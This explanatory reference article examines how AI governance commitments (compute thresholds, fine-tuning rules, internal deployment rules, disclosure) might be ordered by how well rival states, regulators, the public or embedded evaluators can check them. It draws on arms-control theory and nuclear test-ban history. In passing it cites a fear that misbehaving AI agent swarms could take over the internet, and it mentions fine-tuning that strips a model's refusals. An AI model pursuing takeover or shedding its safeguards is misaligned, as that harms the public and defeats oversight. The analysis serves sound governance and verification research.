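# Sequencing AI governance commitments from observable to less observable practices

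## The commitments and who can observe them

AI governance commitments are promises that governments and AI companies make about how they will build and use artificial intelligence. Some concern things visible in satellite photographs, such as the size of a data centre. Others concern work on a company's own machines that leaves no trace outside the company, such as the tasks its engineers give an unreleased model. Sequencing commitments means choosing the order in which the parties take them on.

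Two governments that distrust each other, or a government and half a dozen competing developers, need to decide which AI commitments to agree on first because they don't have time to negotiate everything at once, and neither side can check whether the other keeps many of the proposed commitments. One proposal is to start with measures that outsiders can see and leave the hidden ones until trust and the means of checking have grown. This proposal is vague unless it specifies which outsiders would observe the measures and which of several meanings of "first" it intends.

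### One model, from building site to release

The four kinds of commitment that matter most here are compute thresholds, fine-tuning rules, internal deployment rules and disclosure. This section introduces them using a hypothetical developer's new model as an example.

Training a leading AI model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains. The term "compute" refers to both the chips and the processing work they do. Training, in which the model learns from a vast body of data, uses more compute than any other part of development. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For example, two governments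 might promise that no company on their soil will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred million billion billion operations. This promise is only partly observable, because anyone with satellite pictures can find the data centre, but the pictures do not show what its chips have been calculating for the past three months.

Next the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, usually with far less compute, to change how it behaves. Developers often do this to make the model refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often also keep a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, for their own researchers. A commitment on fine-tuning might require the developer to repeat its safety tests whenever further training changes what the model can do. Fine-tuning doesn't involve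 a new building that outsiders could see, and a model used only inside the company may not get a new version number either.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of what companies already reveal. Anthropic also reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with a preview version. A commitment on internal deployment might require a human expert to review every change the model makes to the software that trains its successor.

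After release, users complain about the product, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates none of these signals, so outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to tell them or a law requires disclosure.

Disclosure is a duty to publish information, or to give it to a regulator or another government. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable ones), requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Disclosure can apply to any stage of a model's life, from development onwards, but somebody still has to check whether the disclosed information is true.

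### Four observers

Observability is how reliably and how soon a given outsider can tell whether a party is keeping a commitment. It varies by outsider because some have access to much more than others.

A rival state can use satellites, trade records and spies, but it has no right to enter a company's facilities. A domestic regulator can demand documents to the extent the law allows. The public sees what the company publishes and what users and reporters uncover. A fourth, newer observer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares this arrangement to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which has offered to accept such evaluators.

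SB 53 gives different observers very different access to the same practice. Under the text the California Legislature adopted, quarterly summaries about internal use go through a confidential channel to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these summaries from California's Public Records Act, so a citizen can't get them through a records request, and a foreign government would have to steal them.

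Even officials may not see these practices clearly. Kwon and Casper observe that the state receives developers' summaries rather than the underlying test data, and that the law sets up no independent way to verify them. An embedded evaluator can see much more. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk teams have. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

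The four observers can't be ranked from best informed to worst, because each is placed to see different things. A team of six evaluators inside one company can learn a lot about how that company uses its models, but nothing about whether a ministry on another continent has filled a tunnel with chips. An analyst with satellite pictures and shipping records has a better chance of detecting that. Each observer therefore needs a separate scale of visibility, and advice to "start with what is visible" means little until it names the observer.

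### Ways of checking

Observers have two broad ways to check a promise. One is unilateral monitoring, which means checking without the other side's consent, for example by satellite, trade records or intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, finds this useful for tracking the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its spending on chips and power supply, but of limited use for learning what the chips compute. A successful hack can reveal important secrets, but it is unlikely to give steady access to every computation in a rival's data centres. Even monitoring the broad shape needs more work. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that intelligence agencies develop unilateral means of monitoring compute.

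In cooperative verification, one party tries to demonstrate that it is complying and the other examines the evidence, which may come from inspections, logs or devices attached to chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech method in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately if the host let inspectors in. Chips whose location could be verified remotely would make the visits unnecessary, but they would probably need better protection against tampering than chips have now. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

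Hosts have a reason to restrict access, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. This problem is known as the transparency-security tradeoff, and Harack and colleagues treat it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

A declaration is a formal statement of what a party has or does, which others can test for truth and completeness. It proves nothing on its own, but it lets others check a specific claim instead of conducting an open-ended search. If a government declares forty large data centres and a satellite finds a forty-first, others have evidence of the omission without entering a building. Harack and colleagues consider unilateral monitoring crucial here because it makes false or incomplete declarations hard to get away with.

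### Three meanings of "first"

People who argue about what should come first are often arguing about different things. They may mean the order in which parties negotiate measures, the order in which measures take effect, or the order in which parties join.

A commitment can take effect years after it is negotiated. Diplomats could settle a text on internal deployment now and let it bind only once inspectors have the tools to enforce it. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use them, and that work on some of them has to start early. A measure that takes effect last may therefore need to come up early in the talks, or nobody will fund the tools for it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) separates the order of negotiation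 from the order of implementation. It is a single agreement, implemented in stages that build up to it from present conditions.

Amodei's essay proposes embedded evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, though it adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with allied states, which would track advanced chips and share some aggregated information about data centres. They could later build on this by agreeing not to use such chips for excessively risky training runs.

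The two plans conflict less than they seem to, even though Amodei's starts with practices deep inside a company and the other starts with hardware. Evaluators who work inside the company can observe its internal practices, so Amodei's plan does start with something visible to them. Those practices are nearly invisible to the Chinese government, which has no one on the evaluation team and little reason to trust an American nonprofit's account.

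### The proposal and the doubts about it

In its strongest form, the proposal sets the order in which measures take effect between parties that do not trust each other. The parties begin with commitments about large data centres and stocks of chips, which each side can check fairly well by itself. They add declarations, and then inspections to test the declarations. Then they limit the size of training runs. Binding rules on internal deployment and fine-tuning come last, but research into how to check them starts on the first day.

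Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable and quantifiable, that people can be denied access to it, and that a very small number of firms dominate key steps in its supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because they are easy to copy and share. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify even for their developers, and lists compute among the most promising things to check instead.

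There is also a logical argument for this order, which may be the better one. The early steps are part of the later ones, whether or not they build trust. Nobody can show that a country's chips took no part in a forbidden training run without knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart's method first locates the chips, then sets aside sites that could not support a large run, and then accounts for the working hours of the chips at the remaining sites until too few hours are unexplained to carry out a violation.

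The time needed to develop verification is another reason to start with observable practices. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules about data-centre computations would not be verifiable if states adopted them today, but would be after five years of serious effort. Parties that promised everything now would mostly have to take each other's word for it, but waiting for a complete agreement would leave them with nothing in the meantime. A defender of the proposal can think the hidden practices are more dangerous and still want to begin with the observable ones.

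Three remaining doubts are serious enough to decide the matter. The first is displacement, in which an activity shifts from a form that an agreement limits to one that it does not limit or that others cannot observe. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water did not cover underground testing, and AI work can shift in more ways than nuclear testing could. It can move from one large site to many small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that current methods can find a large data centre but may not work on a facility the size of a single rack, and Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Work can also move from training to fine-tuning, or from products on sale to models that never leave the company.

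Delay is another problem with the proposal. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Even if this took three times as long, such a swarm could exist before a five-year programme of preparation ended. Worse, the acceleration he describes happens through internal deployment, which is among the last practices the proposal would address.

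The remaining doubt is that everyone might keep every visible promise while outsiders wrongly conclude that the danger is under control. The size of a training run is at best a rough proxy for risk, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some narrow models are dangerous despite using little compute, which limits their approach. Disclosure can also give false assurance, because a quarterly summary looks like oversight even when no official can test it.

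As of December 2026, practice has not followed the proposed order. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators, and six AI companies have signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The United States and China have a dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a plan for an incident-reporting channel, but they have announced no shared limit on compute.

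## How to rate a commitment by how well it can be checked

To put commitments in order of observability, negotiators need a way to score each one. It isn't enough to name an observer and ask whether a promise is "verifiable", because the answer also depends on how fast cheating pays off and on how much a party gives away by submitting to checks. Six narrower questions bring these differences out:

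1. What physical or documentary trace does a breach leave?
2. Who can see that trace without the other party's consent?
3. What access would settle a doubt?
4. How soon would an observer detect a breach, compared with the time needed to respond?
5. How often does innocent activity look like a breach?
6. What secrets does the access expose?

The limits on battleships between the two world wars score well on all six. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses British government records to show why the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. A large warship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and rivals had time to react. The Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but it hardly mattered. Countries also avoided revealing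 secrets because they didn't have to open their dockyards to foreigners.

The promise to train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP is much harder to check. A forbidden run leaves traces in power use, in computer logs and in the finished model, but satellites cannot pick up most of them. Harack and colleagues note that even with substantial data on how chips are working, an observer finds it very hard to classify the work, even when nobody is hiding anything, so innocent activity looks much like a breach. Code, data and logs would settle the doubt, but they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that leading developers tend to work on a model for several months, so a quarterly report could arrive after the forbidden model is finished.

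The question about access is hardest to answer for a promise not to do something. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues point out, but no demonstration proves that it lacks one. Even if inspectors see everything one research team does, the state could have another team they don't know about. Accounting for chips and the hours they run, as Scher and Thiergart propose, avoids part of this problem. Secret chip production would make those accounts inaccurate, though a country that spends heavily on known factories has less money and fewer engineers for secret ones.

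### Why more access can sink a deal

Demanding more access in response to a low score often fails, and Coe and Vaynman explain why. Arming is expensive, so rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to do less of it. They seldom agree, and the standard explanation is that they fear secret cheating. But a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so a good theory has to explain why states refuse.

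In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state watches another that might arm. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement of their dispute or takes costly action, such as sanctions, a military strike or arming in turn. The watched state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to spend secretly on arms. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes public at once. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the watched state has opened itself to monitoring.

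A deal saves both sides the cost of arms and conflict, and the watching state can use the saving to reward the watched state for not arming. If the watched state cheats, it loses this reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the probability that the arming succeeds and τ is the probability that the watching state detects arming that fails. The watched state complies when this expected loss is at least as large as its expected net gain from arming. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring that meets this condition the transparency requirement.

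There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that a deal can include. Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons may learn how to attack the base. Past some point, the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and the watched state foresees this and refuses. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. If satellites and spies can't provide the minimum amount of monitoring by themselves, a deal is possible only when that minimum is no higher than the maximum.

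In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a party was complying, the maximum would disappear. The two states could then always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, even if the monitoring were imperfect. For AI, this suggests that researchers should develop checks that expose less unrelated information, as well as checks that detect more violations.

However, Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that arming brings power but no income, which suits missiles better than AI because a frontier training run also produces something to sell. They acknowledge that the model does not cover deals that sacrifice valuable civilian activity to make military limits easier to monitor. For AI, that sacrifice could cancel the whole benefit of a deal, even before the effects of inspections are considered.

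### Two conditions, with numbers

Two inequalities capture most of this in a simpler form. A party complies if

pL > G

where p is the chance that others detect a breach in time to respond, L is what the party loses if they do, and G is what it gains by cheating. The other party accepts the deal if

B > q(1 − p)D + S

where B is its benefit from the deal, q is the chance that the first party cheats, D is the damage from cheating that nobody detects, and S is the cost of the secrets it must itself reveal. S belongs here because access is usually mutual, and a government that wants to read its rival's logs will have to show its own.

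The numbers below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units. Let G be 20 and L be 50, so p must exceed 40%. Let B be 30 and D be 100. Suppose q is 60% when cheating is advantageous and 20% when it isn't. Even then, q stays above zero because governments misjudge their odds and agencies sometimes disobey.

| Access (illustrative) | p | pL (must exceed 20) | q(1 − p)D | S | Total cost (must stay below 30) | Result |
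|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and trade records only | 20% | 10 | 48 | 0 | 48 | No deal: cheating pays |
| Inspectors count chips | 60% | 30 | 8 | 8 | 16 | Deal |
| Inspectors also read code and logs | 90% | 45 | 2 | 35 | 37 | No deal: the secrets cost too much |

Reading code and logs reduces the expected damage by 6 but increases the loss from exposed secrets by 27, so the most thorough check ends a deal that a weaker check would have sustained. A device that achieved the same 90% while exposing secrets worth only 10 would reduce the total loss to 12, and the deal would continue.

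False alarms make the first condition harder to meet. If observers wrongly punish an honest party with probability f, that party expects to lose fL even when it complies, and the condition becomes (p − f)L > G. With p at 60% and f at 25%, the left side is 17.5, which is too low to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain. Negotiators can reduce the problem by making the first response to a suspicious finding mild. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to more intrusive checks, and then to a temporary pause of the suspect cluster or a partial penalty.

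The amount of monitoring a commitment needs also depends on the limit it sets. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons shift the balance of power much less when everyone has a hundred. Similarly, a developer that exceeds a compute threshold by 5% probably gains little, so a check that misses small excesses may be good enough, but a total ban on some type of model would need a much better check.

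### Iraq and the missile treaty

In Iraq in the 1990s, the minimum access needed to verify compliance exceeded the maximum the regime could safely allow. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's earlier weapons work, and parts of it stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute, so only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. But the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam's security, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. An AI company or government that refuses access may likewise have reasons other than hiding a violation,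 so a refusal should count as only weak evidence of one.

In the talks on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by contrast, the negotiators accepted a somewhat lower p in exchange for a much lower S. Satellites could watch fixed silos, but these missiles moved on trucks, so both sides needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In later talks it asked for access to a single production site and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

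Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of their cases, not the share of failed arms control that the tradeoff explains, and they chose the cases themselves. The documents are stronger evidence because officials in several countries wrote down this exact worry while deciding what to refuse.

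### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

The tradeoff between access and exposure is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development diverge, how users deploy the technology and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Observers need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more when integration is high.

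Vaynman and Volpe apply this to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Long-range missiles after 1970 were distinctive and had few uses, and the superpowers limited them. Nuclear plants can supply power stations or bomb programs, but they are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so governments could tolerate inspectors inside them. Warships and aircraft have many uses but look different from their civilian counterparts, and states limited them using intelligence or restricted visits. Five cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, combined low distinguishability with high integration, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Five cases are few, and Vaynman and Volpe coded the categories themselves, but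 the pattern agrees with what negotiators wrote at the time.

The two studies disagree about why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in limiting missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets, since military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites above ground. Better satellites and changes in the rockets both raise the chance of detection, and parties can bring about the second by agreement. Harack and colleagues cite the START treaty on nuclear arms, which required each side to broadcast data from its missile tests in a form the other could read. An AI agreement might similarly require developers to keep large training runs at registered sites, away from the chips that serve customers.

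Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and both armies and firms will use AI for so many things that inspections would expose too much. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, by watching for the effects of what others do with AI. They concede that this lets a state respond only after the damage has occurred.

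Their forecast is weaker for compute thresholds than for weapons. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so no attempts to control chips are recorded. A threshold also requires only telling large runs from small ones, not military AI from civilian AI. Harack and colleagues add that this earlier work did not consider technology that can test a computation without revealing its contents. The objection is fair in principle, but Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

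Pessimism about checking commitments on fine-tuning and internal deployment seems justified. A fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals uses the same chips and software as one that strengthens them. Inside a company, a permitted task and a forbidden one may differ only in the instructions an engineer types. Watching for effects doesn't help much either, because the first effects of internal use stay inside the company.

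### Declared and undeclared activity

A single score can hide the fact that checking involves several separate jobs. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, organisations declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have four tasks, two for declared activity and two for undeclared activity:

- **Accuracy:** confirm that the party really did what it declared.
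- **Compliance:** confirm that the declared work obeys the rules. A developer might honestly list a deployment and hope that nobody notices a missing approval.
- **Hidden use:** confirm that declared clusters are not doing extra work on the side.
- **Hidden clusters:** confirm that no large undeclared collection of chips exists.

Embedded evaluators are best placed for the first three tasks, and intelligence agencies for the last. The tasks also expose different secrets. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithms. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is a good reason to ask for ownership declarations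 early.

Several checks on the same task can reinforce one another. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks that a cheater could evade with probabilities of 20% and 5%. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. But if every trick that beats the stronger check also beats the weaker one, the chance stays at 5%. Two sensors that rely on the same compromised chip would have this weakness, whereas a power meter and a whistleblower probably wouldn't.

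A cheat needs to get past the checks on only one task and will choose the easiest, so the chances of evading checks on different tasks do not multiply in this way. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose two independent checks leave a 1% chance of hiding extra work at declared sites, but inspectors have only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster. The cheat builds the hidden cluster, and p for the whole agreement is 30%. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, pL is 15 against a gain of 20, so cheating is still worthwhile despite the excellent checks at declared sites. The expense of a secret data centre would deter some cheats because it reduces G.

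The framework covers only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, so it excludes many fine-tuning jobs. Devices that record traffic between chips, or security features built into the chips, might extend checks to small-scale use of frontier models, but neither is ready for this. Inspectors who rely on samples and estimates may also be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise, so the framework covers a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data but may not cover a rule on every item.

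### What states could verify now and in five years

Harack and colleagues rate how verifiable different types of agreement would be if states adopted them in 2025, and again after five years of serious effort. Agreements to pool resources for a shared goal are verifiable at both dates, because joint institutions normally show their members what they do with the money and equipment. Agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks are too, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. The rating for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies rises from "no" to "maybe". Rules on data-centre computations improve the most, from "no" to "yes". The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

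The agreements that were already verifiable in 2025 commit states to giving or building something, while those that limit what states do with AI rated poorly on verifiability. A joint safety project could therefore come before any limit on compute, but the usual list of visible first steps leaves such projects out.

The grades are more credible because Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, and a scheme that works under them should also work in easier conditions. They assume that developers can split training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites too. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute yields more capable models. The other two assumptions are that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

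The grades are less cautious in other ways. The five-year column assumes that governments make a serious effort, and the analysis assumes that specialised AI chips keep a large advantage over ordinary ones. The "yes" for data centres doesn't cover small changes to an openly released model, which anyone can make on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. Compute thresholds, internal deployment and a developer's own fine-tuning all concern activity in data centres, so they share a single grade, which can't be used to decide which should come first.

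### Ratings for four observers

The table below rates the four kinds of commitment separately. The ratings are this reference's judgement, based on the six questions and the access observers had in December 2026. "High" means the observer would probably detect a serious breach in time to respond. "Medium" means the observer would probably detect a large or prolonged breach, perhaps late. "Low" means detection would depend on a leak, a defector or luck. The disclosure rating covers whether the contents are true and complete, since anyone entitled to a document can tell whether it arrived.

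When a rival state does the checking, the highest rating is medium, for compute thresholds. They rate that high because a country without enough chips cannot break the threshold. A promise about the number and size of data centres would rate higher. The ratings therefore support leaving commitments on internal deployment and fine-tuning until later if a rival state is checking them, but not if an embedded evaluator is.

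| Commitment | Rival state | Domestic regulator | Public | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | **Medium.** Can find most large sites and estimate their capacity, but not what the chips compute. | **Medium.** Can demand records from developers and cloud providers where the law allows, but may struggle to test them. | **Low.** Sees buildings and whatever figures the company publishes. | **High** within the company, where training records are available. Blind to other firms and secret sites. |
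| Disclosure | **Low.** Can compare published claims about data centres with satellite pictures, but cannot read confidential filings. | **Medium.** Can compare filings over time and question the developer, but often receives summaries without the underlying data. | **Low.** Can test claims about released models, but not about anything internal. | **High.** Can compare what the company reports with its internal records. |
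| Internal deployment | **Low.** Needs a spy or a successful hack, and neither gives steady coverage. | **Low.** Depends mostly on the developer's own account. | **Low.** No outside users exist to notice a problem. | **High** where access covers the relevant tools and teams. Could miss a project that managers keep separate. |
| Fine-tuning | **Low.** Jobs can be short and cheap, and look like ordinary work. | **Low.** Can ask a developer for records, but cannot follow changes that others make to open models. | **Low.** May notice changed behaviour in a released model, but not the cause. | **Medium.** Can see training records, but many small runs are hard to review, and copies outside the company are out of reach. |

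## What earlier treaties show about starting with visible limits

Governments have started with visible limits before, in nuclear testing, missile treaties and trade. The useful questions in each case are what the parties agreed to, what they left out, where the activity moved and whether a later agreement covered the missing part. The Biological Weapons Convention is a contrast because it banned a hidden practice from the start without providing a way to check compliance.

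### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal a nuclear test in the atmosphere. A deep underground test releases no debris, so the only evidence at a distance is a tremor, which looks much like an earthquake. As Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the scientists had data from just one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test in Nevada in 1957.

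They recommended a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Within months, new American data seemed to show that this estimate was far too optimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that even Air Force scientists had wondered about the earthquake estimates, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

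If instrument readings were inconclusive, inspectors would have to visit the site. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) put the figure at eight to ten, and by February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States was asking for seven. Khrushchev had offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, and offered two or three after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April 1963, describes a further Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

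The two sides were therefore only one or two inspections a year apart, and they still failed to agree. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, came from a seismologist. The dispute over numbers also reflected other disagreements. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position", a clear case of the transparency-security tradeoff. Even if the two leaders had agreed on a number, a comprehensive ban apparently would have lacked the votes in the US Senate.

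The solution was to drop the part of the ban that needed inspectors. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on "policeable" tests only in April 1959, and Khrushchev had angrily refused. He refused a similar Western draft in 1962 because it permitted underground tests. On July 15, 1963, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspection, "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement". Ten days later the parties had a text of five short articles that did not mention verification. In the preamble, which the National Archives reproduces, they said they were determined to keep negotiating until all nuclear tests had ended.

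Khrushchev's change of mind had little to do with monitoring. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was about to become a nuclear power and would never sign the treaty.

### Where the tests went

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists the number of tests by year, country and type. The table adds up those annual figures for two periods, through 1963 and from 1964 on. "Atmospheric" includes a few underwater tests.

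| Country | Atmospheric, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France (did not sign) | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China (did not sign) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three parties stopped testing in the atmosphere but tested more often overall. Together they averaged about 31 tests of all kinds a year from 1945 to 1963, and about 41 a year, all underground, from 1964 to 1992. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty does not appear to have constrained the superpowers' weapons development.

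The American figures only partly fit the idea that the treaty displaced testing from the atmosphere to underground. The United States held 57 underground tests in 1962, before there was a treaty, and in 1963 it held 43 underground and only four in the atmosphere. Fallout had already made open-air testing inconvenient, and in 1956 testers sometimes waited three weeks for the right wind. The treaty made permanent a move that was well under way. The Soviet figures are better evidence of displacement, because the Soviet Union held 78 atmospheric tests in 1962 and had held only two underground tests before the treaty.

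Some of the underground testing was also a concession to win support for the treaty. Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff to back it in the Senate, so he agreed to their requests for an extensive underground programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Perkovich's *No Losers* describes the same bargain as normal in American politics, where the military's endorsement of a treaty usually requires spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't limit. Displacement can therefore happen openly, without a party secretly looking for loopholes, when a government funds the unlimited activity to get the limit ratified.

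France and China refused to sign the treaty and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them. France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and China in 1980, although the treaty bound neither, and both continued testing underground. The limit may have shaped expectations beyond the treaty's members, but that took 11 years for France and 17 for China.

### Better detection without a better treaty

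Poor detection was probably not the real obstacle to a comprehensive test ban, because no ban followed when detection improved. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. In Nevada, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times as large. With this test and others, monitoring had by the late 1960s reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 170 posts.

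The seismologists made most of this progress by studying the underground tests that the treaty allowed. This supports starting with a partial limit, since a complete ban in 1963 would have left them with far fewer explosions to learn from. But governments did not use the new methods to ban underground tests. Apart from a brief effort in the late 1970s, they put off serious work on a comprehensive ban for a generation. One likely reason is that the public had campaigned mainly against fallout, which was mostly gone by then.

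The next partial limit came in 1974, when the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, explains how the parties tried to make the limit measurable. They confined tests to named sites and agreed to exchange data on the local rock, because the same explosion produces a stronger tremor in some rocks than in others. They also agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a matter for consultation, not a violation.

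An earlier proposal shows why the rock at each test site mattered. In 1960 both sides were ready to limit tests by the size of the tremor, at magnitude 4.75. American experts believed this corresponded to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, so the same limit would have restricted Soviet tests four times as tightly as American ones. A single compute threshold has a similar weakness, because it favours the developer with the better algorithms.

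Neither side ratified the 1974 treaty for 16 years, although both announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit. In 1987 they began to negotiate stronger verification, and scientists from the two countries tried out the methods in joint experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification possible. The new rules allowed on-site inspection of tests with a planned force above 35 kilotons, and direct measurement of the shock wave for those above 50 kilotons. They took effect on December 11, 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

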